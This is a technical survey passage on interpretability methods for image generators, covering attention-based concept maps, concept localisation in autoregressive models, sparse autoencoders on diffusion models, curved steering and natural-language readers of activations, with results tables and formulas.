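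The case for using outputs is mainly empirical. On one test, they gave an average IoU of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for attention weights and 29.7% for value vectors. This is plausibly because a weight only measures how well a query fits a key, whereas an output contains the information the token has collected. Letting concept tokens attend to each other raised the score from 62.0% to 71.0%. Helbling and colleagues suggest that this keeps the concepts distinct.

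They tested the method on real photographs by adding noise and passing the result through the generator Flux. The table gives average IoU in per cent:

| Method | Model | ImageNet, one object | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | — |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | — |
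| Attention weights | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The comparison with Flux's own attention weights is the most informative, because both methods use the same generator. The advantage over DAAM comes partly from using a newer generator.

In the tests with one object or class, the researchers gave each method the name of something that was in the photograph. These tests therefore can't reveal what a map does when the named object is absent. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show that maps from several methods highlight a dog when asked for a cat. They trace this to overlapping text embeddings. The vector for "cat" can be split into a part along "dog" and a remainder at right angles to it, so if a map $V$ depends linearly on the text vector,

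$$V_{\text{cat}}=\cos\theta\;V_{\text{dog}}+V_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two text vectors. Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, the average cosine similarity was 0.59. The map for "cat" would then contain a copy of the dog map at about 59% strength. This is only an approximation for attention maps, since a softmax isn't linear. ConceptAttention's comparison between concepts should help when "dog" is also on the list, but if the only alternatives are "grass" and "sky", a dog will probably count as a cat.

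### Outlines and causes

A high segmentation score is weak evidence of what caused an object to appear. DINO's attention outlined objects almost as well as ConceptAttention on ImageNet, although DINO doesn't generate pictures. ConceptAttention's own tokens can't have caused anything in the picture, because no information flows from them to the image. Its maps show where the denoiser's vectors resemble a concept, which helps locate objects but doesn't explain how the objects got there. To show a cause, researchers need to change the activity that a map marks and check whether the object changes.

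In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the token that received the most attention in each attention head at each denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3. In the middle layer they studied, this token received about 9.5% of all attention, yet blocking it changed the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt by only 0.0005 over 553 prompts. It did change how the pictures looked, by about six times as much as blocking random tokens did.

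Heavy attention to a token therefore doesn't mean that the picture needs it to match the prompt. However, Wu and Summa didn't determine which blocked tokens were content words and which were padding or markers, so their result doesn't show that a generator could ignore the word "cat" and still draw a cat. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that attention in diffusion models concentrated near the boundary between text and image tokens and at the corners of the picture. This is another reason not to treat a large attention weight as a sign of meaning.

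*Seg4Diff* (2025), also studying Stable Diffusion 3, found a closer link between attention maps and what determines the image's content. Blurring the attention from image tokens to text tokens in the layers that best aligned words with image regions produced pictures that no longer fitted the prompt, while blurring it in other layers changed little. The maps can therefore help identify which layers matter for following the prompt. Blurring affects all words at once, though, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of one word on one region.

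Some features of a generated image are not specified by any word in the prompt. For example, "a photo of flowers" leaves the colour to the model. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, trained probes to predict such choices from the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The probes for gender were generally more accurate after self-attention layers, where image positions exchange information, than after cross-attention layers. Steering a few self-attention layers lowered a measure of gender imbalance in pictures of people from 0.564 to 0.087, where 0 means the intended balance. A heat map for a prompt word would not show how the model makes these choices.

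### What changes between early and late layers

ConceptAttention works better in deeper layers, which Helbling and colleagues attribute to more refined representations. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) challenges a common account of what changes with depth. Researchers often use a denoiser's activations to match corresponding points in two images, such as the left ears of two cats. Accuracy peaks somewhere in the middle of the network. The usual explanation is that representations go from coarse to fine with depth, and that the middle layers have the right level of detail for matching.

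Meng and colleagues argue that much of the fall has a different cause. In their account, the early layers store information about the noise and the image, the middle layers represent the image's meaning, and the late layers add the denoiser's prediction target, such as the noise. The late layers still contain the meaning, but it is harder to read.

The main evidence comes from adding a small trained linear layer to the matching test. This layer couldn't recover relevant information that the late layers had lost. Accuracy improved throughout the network, but most in the late layers, which suggests that they still held much of that information.

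Meng and colleagues also set part of the early layers' output to zero. The denoiser's prediction error rose from 0.385 to 0.418, but matching accuracy improved. Zeroing part of the middle layers' output raised the error to 0.426 and made matching worse. This supports the claim that early and middle layers do different jobs. Models trained to predict different targets also had differently shaped accuracy curves, as expected under the account. But the experiments don't rule out a change from coarse to fine, and the researchers accept that both could happen together.

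The objection barely applies to ConceptAttention, because Meng and colleagues didn't test attention maps and trained smaller transformers of an older design instead of studying Flux. Their results do give a reason to doubt that deeper layers always hold more refined concepts, or that a poor map means the concept is missing. But ConceptAttention's segmentation scores don't depend on why some layers work better than others. The layers it uses also come before a long series of single-stream layers in Flux, so its improvement with depth doesn't rule out a decline in later layers.

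### Localisation in autoregressive generators

Some newer generators don't remove noise at all. A next-scale autoregressive model first predicts a very coarse grid of image tokens and then a series of finer grids, each based on the prompt and the coarser ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, traced concepts through such models in October 2026. Their method, LoCo, gives a score to every combination of layer, scale and grid position. For one attention head, the score of position $p$ is

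$$\text{score}(p)=\Big\|\sum_{j\in c}a_{pj}\,v_j\Big\|,$$

where $a_{pj}$ is the attention that the position pays to token $j$ of the concept, and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. A weight of 0.3 on a value vector of length 2 gives 0.6, while a weight of 0.5 on one of length 0.2 gives only 0.1. The score therefore measures how much information arrives, which attention weights alone can't show.

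The researchers averaged the scores over many prompts for a concept and selected the highest 5%. They then changed the text that these positions received. For "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", the selected positions got the vectors for "a person walking in a snowy forest", while all others kept the original prompt. They compared this with changing the lowest-scoring 5% and a random 5%. The table gives CLIP similarity for the model Infinity, averaged over 500 prompts:

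| Positions changed | Similarity to the concept | Similarity to the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The concept faded when the selected positions stopped receiving it, which is direct causal evidence that they help produce it. Another test compared LoCo with a search through every block of one layer and one scale for the one whose change weakened the concept most. Changing that block reduced similarity to the concept by 0.102, compared with 0.099 for LoCo, which needs no such search.

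The evidence is weaker for exact positions in the picture. In an analysis of nudity, 94.7% of the signal that LoCo intercepted came from the two coarsest scales, where the grid is too small to outline an object. Random positions mostly fall on the finer scales, which have many more positions, so the random control differs in scale as well as location. A better control would choose random positions within the same layers and scales.

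In a separate experiment that used further training to remove nudity, most of the reduction was possible without choosing positions. Across 4,703 prompts, a detector found 211 cases of nudity with the original model, 87 when training was limited to selected layers and scales, and 75 when it was also limited to selected positions.

The selected positions also affect more than the target concept. When Jiang and colleagues used the text swap to suppress nudity, the FID of Infinity's pictures for ordinary COCO captions rose from 29.3 to 52.4. FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so higher is worse.

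## Sparse features inside image generators

A heat map can only show a concept that someone has named in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts without being given their names. Researchers can then add or remove the direction for a concept while the picture is forming to see what changes. In CLIP, an SAE works on one final vector per image or caption, but a generator computes a separate vector for every layer, denoising step and position in the picture, so researchers also have to find out where and when each direction acts.

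### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) simplified the problem by starting with SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can produce a picture in a single step. Text enters its U-Net through 11 blocks with cross-attention. They switched off each block in turn and kept the four that affected the picture most.

They trained an SAE for each of these blocks on the update $\Delta D$, the block's output minus its input, so the SAE's directions describe what the block adds. They collected 384 million of these updates per block by generating pictures from 1.5 million captions in the web collection LAION-COCO. The best SAEs had 5,120 directions, with 160 active at each position.

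To test a direction $f_k$, the researchers changed the update at position $(i,j)$ to

$$\Delta D'_{ij}=\Delta D_{ij}+A_{ij}f_k.$$

The number $A_{ij}$ sets the strength at that position, and negative values weaken the feature. Using earlier SAEs with only 10 active directions, they examined a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party:

| Block | Position in the U-Net | What its directions did |
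|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Shrinking path | Composition: weakening them removed tents, strings of lights or people in the background |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Active at places such as the lower right of faces, with hardly any visible effect |
| up.0.0 | Enlarging path | Local details such as buttons and collars |
| up.0.1 | Enlarging path | Light, colour and texture, such as a shift between blue and orange |

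These descriptions come from looking at pictures, so the researchers also built a test called RIEBench. It starts two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. A segmentation model outlines both animals. Each direction gets the score

$$\gamma_k=\frac{s_k^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s_k^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}},$$

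where $s_k$ is its average coefficient inside the outline. A direction that accounts for 3% of the total in the pig and 1% in the bunny scores 0.02. The program then generates the bunny again while adding the directions with the highest scores and subtracting those with the lowest.

The test covers 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit. For a given amount of visible change, SAE directions usually brought the picture closer to the new prompt than did either individual neurons or adding the whole difference between the two sets of activations. Deleting objects was the exception, because the object often moved elsewhere. Adding the whole difference was still highly effective, and the SAE edits came to resemble it as the researchers transferred more directions. The SAE's main benefit is therefore that a few directions are often enough, and people can inspect them.

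Most of the directions selected for colour, material, background and style edits came from up.0.1, and most of those selected for other edits came from up.0.0. Directions from down.2.1 had strong effects when the researchers applied them by hand, but the test rarely selected them, probably because two pictures with the same noise and nearly the same prompt already share a composition. The count also only records which directions differ between the pictures and doesn't measure how much each one changes the result.

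The SAEs had seen only single-step generation, but they also reconstructed activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. Editing SDXL needed one adjustment, because classifier-free guidance combines a run with the prompt and a run without it. Suppose that adding a direction shifts the predicted noise by $\delta$ in either run, and that the guidance strength $s$ is 7.5. The guided prediction then shifts by:

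- $\delta$ if the program adds the direction in both runs
- $s\delta=7.5\delta$ if it adds the direction only in the run with the prompt
- $(2s-1)\delta=14\delta$ if it also subtracts the direction in the run without the prompt

This matches what Surkov and colleagues saw with a direction for tiger stripes. Adding the direction in both runs did not produce stripes, even at twice the strength. The last option worked best.

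### When layout and style become fixed

A dictionary learned from one step can't show which features matter at other steps. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, therefore trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. They used 200,000 LAION-COCO prompts and trained on the updates from three cross-attention blocks, one at the U-Net's bottleneck and one on either side of it.

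To name the directions, the researchers generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and had vision models outline and label the objects. They gave a direction an object's name if the area where the direction was active overlapped the object with an IoU above 0.5. They could then predict where a noun from the prompt would appear by finding positions whose active directions had names similar to that noun.

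On 5,000 new prompts, the outlines predicted from the bottleneck block at the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's own estimate of the finished picture had no recognisable content at that point. Accuracy was much higher by the middle step and then levelled off. Early prediction is possible in principle because the sampler, DDIM, normally adds no fresh noise. The prompt and the starting noise then determine the whole picture, and the network receives both in its first pass.

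An IoU of 0.26 is low. When Tang and colleagues tested heat maps on a different set of pictures, simply marking the whole picture scored 0.21. Better evidence that the layout takes shape early comes from changing it. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its directions there and weakening them elsewhere. They also added directions for a cartoon look, paintings and beaches across the whole picture. All these edits were at the bottleneck:

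| Stage | Moving an object | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% of denoising | The object appears in the chosen quarter | The composition changes, but the style doesn't appear |
| Next 40% | The layout stays, with some distortions | The style appears and the layout stays |
| Last 20% | Small details change | Small textures change |

In one middle-stage edit, the large book stayed where it was and a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book.

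The results for layout are convincing because the same kind of edit worked early and failed later. The early failure of style edits is less clear because the researchers chose the style directions at the middle step and looked for counterparts at other steps by comparing object names, which describe style poorly. The final stage was also half as long as the others, so its edits had less time to act. However, Surkov and colleagues saw a similar order in SDXL, where the style directions of up.0.1 began to work later than the composition directions of down.2.1.

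### Separating change from what stays the same

If each step has its own SAE, nothing links the "cat" direction at one step to the "cat" direction at the next. A single SAE trained on the whole sequence of activations would provide that link. But much of each activation repeats the previous one, so many of the SAE's directions would describe content that the model is only carrying forward.

Yeung and colleagues removed the repeated part before training. They recorded activations $a_i$ at six points in Stable Diffusion 1.5's 50 steps, using the cross-attention update at the bottleneck and 50,000 generated pictures. At each position in the picture, they fitted a linear prediction of every activation from the one before it, and kept only the error:

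$$r_i=a_i-(W_i a_{i-1}+b_i).$$

The SAE receives the first activation followed by the five errors. Suppose a feature appears at the third point and then fades slowly, with activations 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If each prediction is 0.9 times the previous activation, the SAE receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, after rounding. A direction then has to reconstruct one nonzero value instead of four, and the position of that value shows when the feature appeared. Applying the predictions forward from it recovers the original activations.

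In the real data, the linear predictions explained 67% of the variance at the later points. The SAE's directions became much more specific in time. With the subtraction, 64% of them concentrated at least three fifths of their squared change in a single transition, compared with only 4% without it. But the SAE explained less of the variance in the original activations (47% instead of 58%).

To create a test with a known answer, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt at one of four steps during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They then estimated when the switch happened from the profiles of the five directions whose coefficients changed most. They identified the right step in 60% of 1,160 cases, while the SAE without the subtraction did no better than chance (25%).

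Separate SAEs for each step did better in a related test, where a classifier used all the directions to identify the step of the switch. With the same prediction errors as input, the separate SAEs reached 63% and the combined SAE reached 45%. The combined SAE's advantage is therefore that researchers can follow one feature over time. The switch tests the timing of the directions but not what each one does to the picture, and Yeung and colleagues leave the directions' meaning and causal role open.

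### Dictionaries for diffusion transformers

A U-Net's shrinking and enlarging paths suggest how its parts divide the work, but a diffusion transformer has no such paths. Three studies trained dictionaries on diffusion transformers: *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025), *TIDE*, and *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

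| Study | Generator and layers | Dictionary data | Test by changing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shabalin and colleagues | FLUX.1 Schnell, mainly layer 18 | 30 million vectors from one-step pictures | Example edits |
| *TIDE* | PixArt, all 28 layers | 80,000 image–text pairs | Example edits, and loss after reconstruction |
| Xu and colleagues | SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, five layers | Activations of both one-step generators | 1,000 edits with one direction each |

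Shabalin and colleagues first had to reduce the number of inactive directions in their SAE. A few dozen directions hold most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations, and an ordinary SAE learned to reconstruct these while more than 99% of its own directions were almost never active. They rotated the activations onto their main axes of variation and scaled every axis to the same variance, so that low-variance axes counted as much as high-variance ones. The share of inactive directions then fell below 30%.

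The researchers scored how easy the directions were to interpret by having a vision-language model describe the pictures that activated each one, then use the description to recognise other such pictures. SAE directions scored higher than individual neurons, and about as high as a dictionary built from actual activation vectors. Despite the similar scores, the researchers noticed by eye that the SAE directions more often stood for objects, such as hats and faces, while the other dictionary mostly contained colours, textures and regions.

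Steering worked only when the prompt was related to the direction. A direction for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that directions in later layers have little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related.

In *TIDE*, each layer has one SAE for all denoising steps, and the input is scaled and shifted by amounts that depend on the step. On new data, this scaling and shifting raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations only slightly, from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions raised it more, to 0.962, and the two changes together gave 0.964. If the stated sparsity of 5% is the share of active directions, about 3,700 of the 73,728 are active at once. Accurate reconstruction is much easier with that many than with the 50 or so that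 Yeung and colleagues allow.

The reconstructions preserve the information the generator uses, since its denoising loss stayed about the same when they replaced the real activations. Some directions responded to depth or shadows, and others to kinds of objects, such as eagles, or their parts, such as beaks. Changing coefficients in the second-to-last layer removed Rococo ornaments from a house and made a boy look older, but *TIDE* doesn't measure how reliably such edits work.

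Yeung and colleagues compared their SAE with a *TIDE*-style SAE on a transformer that generates images of ImageNet categories. They switched the category at one of three steps and tested whether a classifier could identify the step from five SAE directions. The classifier was right 62% of the time with their SAE and 54% with the *TIDE*-style one, compared with 33% by chance.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs with different designs, and one of them explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its directions. They also use text-to-image search to find the right direction among thousands without describing each one in words. For each direction, they take the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly, at most one per picture, and average their SigLIP 2 embeddings, giving stronger activations more weight. A text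 query then retrieves the direction with the most similar average.

A query for "red dress" may retrieve a direction for dresses of any colour. The researchers therefore also searched with the difference between two text embeddings,

$$r=\frac{t_{\text{red dress}}-t_{\text{dress}}}{\|t_{\text{red dress}}-t_{\text{dress}}\|}.$$

The program adds the retrieved direction only inside the object's outline, at every denoising step. The score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between that region and the query. For comparison, a dense edit adds the average difference between activations from the original prompt and from a prompt that asks for the change. The table gives the increases multiplied by 1,000. The first two columns are averages over 15 dictionaries:

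| Generator | Full query | Difference of queries | Best dictionary | Dense edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 |

A single direction achieved up to 86% of the dense edit's gain. The dictionaries for SANA came from SANA-Sprint, its one-step version, so the directions again carried over to a many-step model. But the scores favour the method because the researchers used SigLIP 2 both to select the direction and to score the result, and reported the best-scoring steering strength in each case. The difference query gave higher scores but didn't consistently reduce changes outside the object.

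### Concepts that generators leave out or overuse

An SAE trained on a generator's activations is poorly suited to finding concepts that the generator lacks. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues instead trained one with 32,000 directions on the image model DINOv2 (*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). To make the directions more reproducible, they required each one to be a weighted average of real training vectors.

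They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B and generated a counterpart for every caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. For each direction $k$, they compared its average coefficient in the two sets:

$$\delta_k=\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[h_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[h_k]\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A concept scores 0.5 when its two averages are equal. The researchers call it suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Either label requires the averages to differ by more than about 2.2.

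Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the plain white areas of documents. The generators overused wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. In all four models, scores were more extreme for suppressed concepts than for overused ones. Scores for the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.41 between version 1.5 and PixArt, and 0.46 between version 1.5 and Kandinsky. Some omissions were specific to one model, such as Kandinsky's failure to draw pans.

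The formula compares average activation, which isn't quite the same as frequency. If a concept appears in 1% of real images and no generated ones, its coefficient must average about 220 in the images where it appears for the score to fall below 0.1. The list of suppressed concepts therefore depends on how the SAE scales its coefficients. Bohacek and colleagues found larger differences for rare concepts, but averages over few images are also less reliable.

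The comparison doesn't identify the cause of a missing concept. An incomplete caption may explain why one generated picture lacks a bird feeder, but a generator that had learned the right frequencies would still draw enough of them overall. Classifier-free guidance might also shift the frequencies by favouring typical pictures. The closest thing to a causal test compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further on human preferences. That version's pictures differed less from the real ones, so further training can reduce the mismatch.

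### Concepts that follow a curve

Steering usually assumes that a concept has one fixed direction, so adding more of the same vector produces more of the concept. In October 2026, Butt, Skierś and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using concepts with natural intermediate stages. For hair, they generated straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily versions from the same noise. They recorded the updates of block 18 in one-step FLUX.1-schnell.

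Suppose the activations for straight, wavy and curly hair are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The vector from straight to curly is (2, 0), and half of it leads to (1, 0), one unit away from wavy. No multiple of this vector reaches wavy. In the real activations, the intermediate stages of every concept lay well off the line between the endpoints. The researchers measured how much of each step was at right angles to this line, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result was usually above 0.7. They conclude that at most 30% of such a step lies along the line. If the measure compares lengths, as its name "residual norm" implies, a value of 0.7 means that 71% of the step's length lies along the line, not 30%.

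Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve $\gamma(z)$ through the stages. A small network estimates where an activation $x$ lies along the curve, $z=e(x)$, and steering by an amount $\alpha$ adds

$$\gamma(z+\alpha)-\gamma(z).$$

If the curve is a straight line, $\gamma(z)=c+zw$, the added vector is the usual $\alpha w$. Otherwise it depends on the starting point, so the step from straight to wavy hair can differ from the step from wavy to curly.

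The researchers fitted the curves on 800 starting noises and tested them on 600 others. The direction score in the table is the cosine similarity between the change in the picture's CLIP embedding and the change in the text's embedding. FID here compares the pictures with those generated directly from the prompts, and a lower score is better.

| Test | Steering | Direction score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
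| FLUX.1-schnell, all five stages | Straight | 0.108 | 47.9 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, all five stages | Curved | 0.170 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev, all five stages | Straight | 0.053 | 46.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev, all five stages | Curved | 0.110 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted on the first three stages | Straight | 0.050 | 89.1 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted on the first three stages | Curved | 0.110 | 61.7 |

With straight steering, hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled, while the curved method produced wavy hair in between. The measured positions of the intermediate stages are more direct evidence that the concept is curved than the sudden change in the picture, because later layers could turn a steady change in activations into a jump.

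Part of the bend may come from the wording, since "wavy" and "curly" could each affect the activations in their own way. The last test makes wording less likely to be the full explanation, because a curve fitted without the last two stages still helped to reach them. The bends are also moderate, as a straight line accounts for about 75% of the variation along the fitted curve for hair and 86% for facial expression. In FLUX.1-schnell, the curves left 47% of the variation between stages unexplained, compared with 62% for straight lines.

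These results are a bigger problem for steering with a single vector than for SAEs. An SAE's dictionary can cover a curve with several directions, each active along part of it, but adding only one of those directions won't move an image through all the stages.

### Describing activations in words

In November 2026, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer questions about a picture that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had not yet finished (*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, 2026). Their method uses no dictionary of directions. A small network condenses the activations of all image positions into 64 vectors, which replace placeholder tokens in the language model's input. Training used 500,000 generated pictures and about 2.5 million questions. The activations came from blocks 8, 14 and 20 of 24, and from steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28,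 with a separate reader for each step.

Some questions were about things the prompt specified, and others were about details left to the generator, such as the colour of a letter. On 1,000 new pictures, the reader answered both kinds better than a vision-language model that looked at the generator's current estimate of the picture. The difference was especially large at step 6, when that estimate was still blurred. The reader also did much better than versions given either no activations or activations from another picture.

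In all these comparisons, the reader could have recovered the prompt from the activations and guessed some of the likely details. It can't have relied on guessing alone, because answers about unspecified details improved during denoising while the prompt stayed the same. After step 6, answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved least, and those about texture, clothing, hair and colour improved much more. This agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that layout appears early. Materials and colours became easier to read mainly between steps 6 and 13, and object counts between steps 13 and 21. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the reader may fail to extract it.

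To test whether the reader had learned something that affects the picture, Yamamoto and colleagues used it to train the generator. To get a pencil sketch, for example, they adjusted a small set of added weights until the reader scored "Pencil" above "Photography" at step 6. With a tight limit on how much the pictures could change, 41% showed the wanted attribute across the eight attributes tested. The rate was 17% for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method, and 16% when the vision-language model replaced the reader. With a looser limit, the rate was 81% using the reader and 76% for Concept Sliders.

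The reader can also help locate the parts of the generator that produce an attribute. The researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, such as one with a red door and one with a blue door. For each of 1,375 components, mostly attention heads and the small networks between attention layers (MLPs), they estimated its effect on the reader's answer:

$$\text{score}_c=(w_c^{\text{red}}-w_c^{\text{blue}})\cdot\bar g_c.$$

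Here $w_c$ is the component's output, and $\bar g_c$ is the average gradient, which measures how sensitive the reader's preference for "red" over "blue" is to that output. They then generated one picture again with the highest-scoring components' outputs taken from the other. The table shows how often the attribute changed to match, averaged over five attributes:

| Components chosen by | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
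|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Activation reader | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

This is strong causal evidence for the selected components as a group, although a language model judged the pictures and the researchers trained each reader only once. MLPs in the earliest blocks scored highly for every attribute, but most of the other top components differed between attributes.
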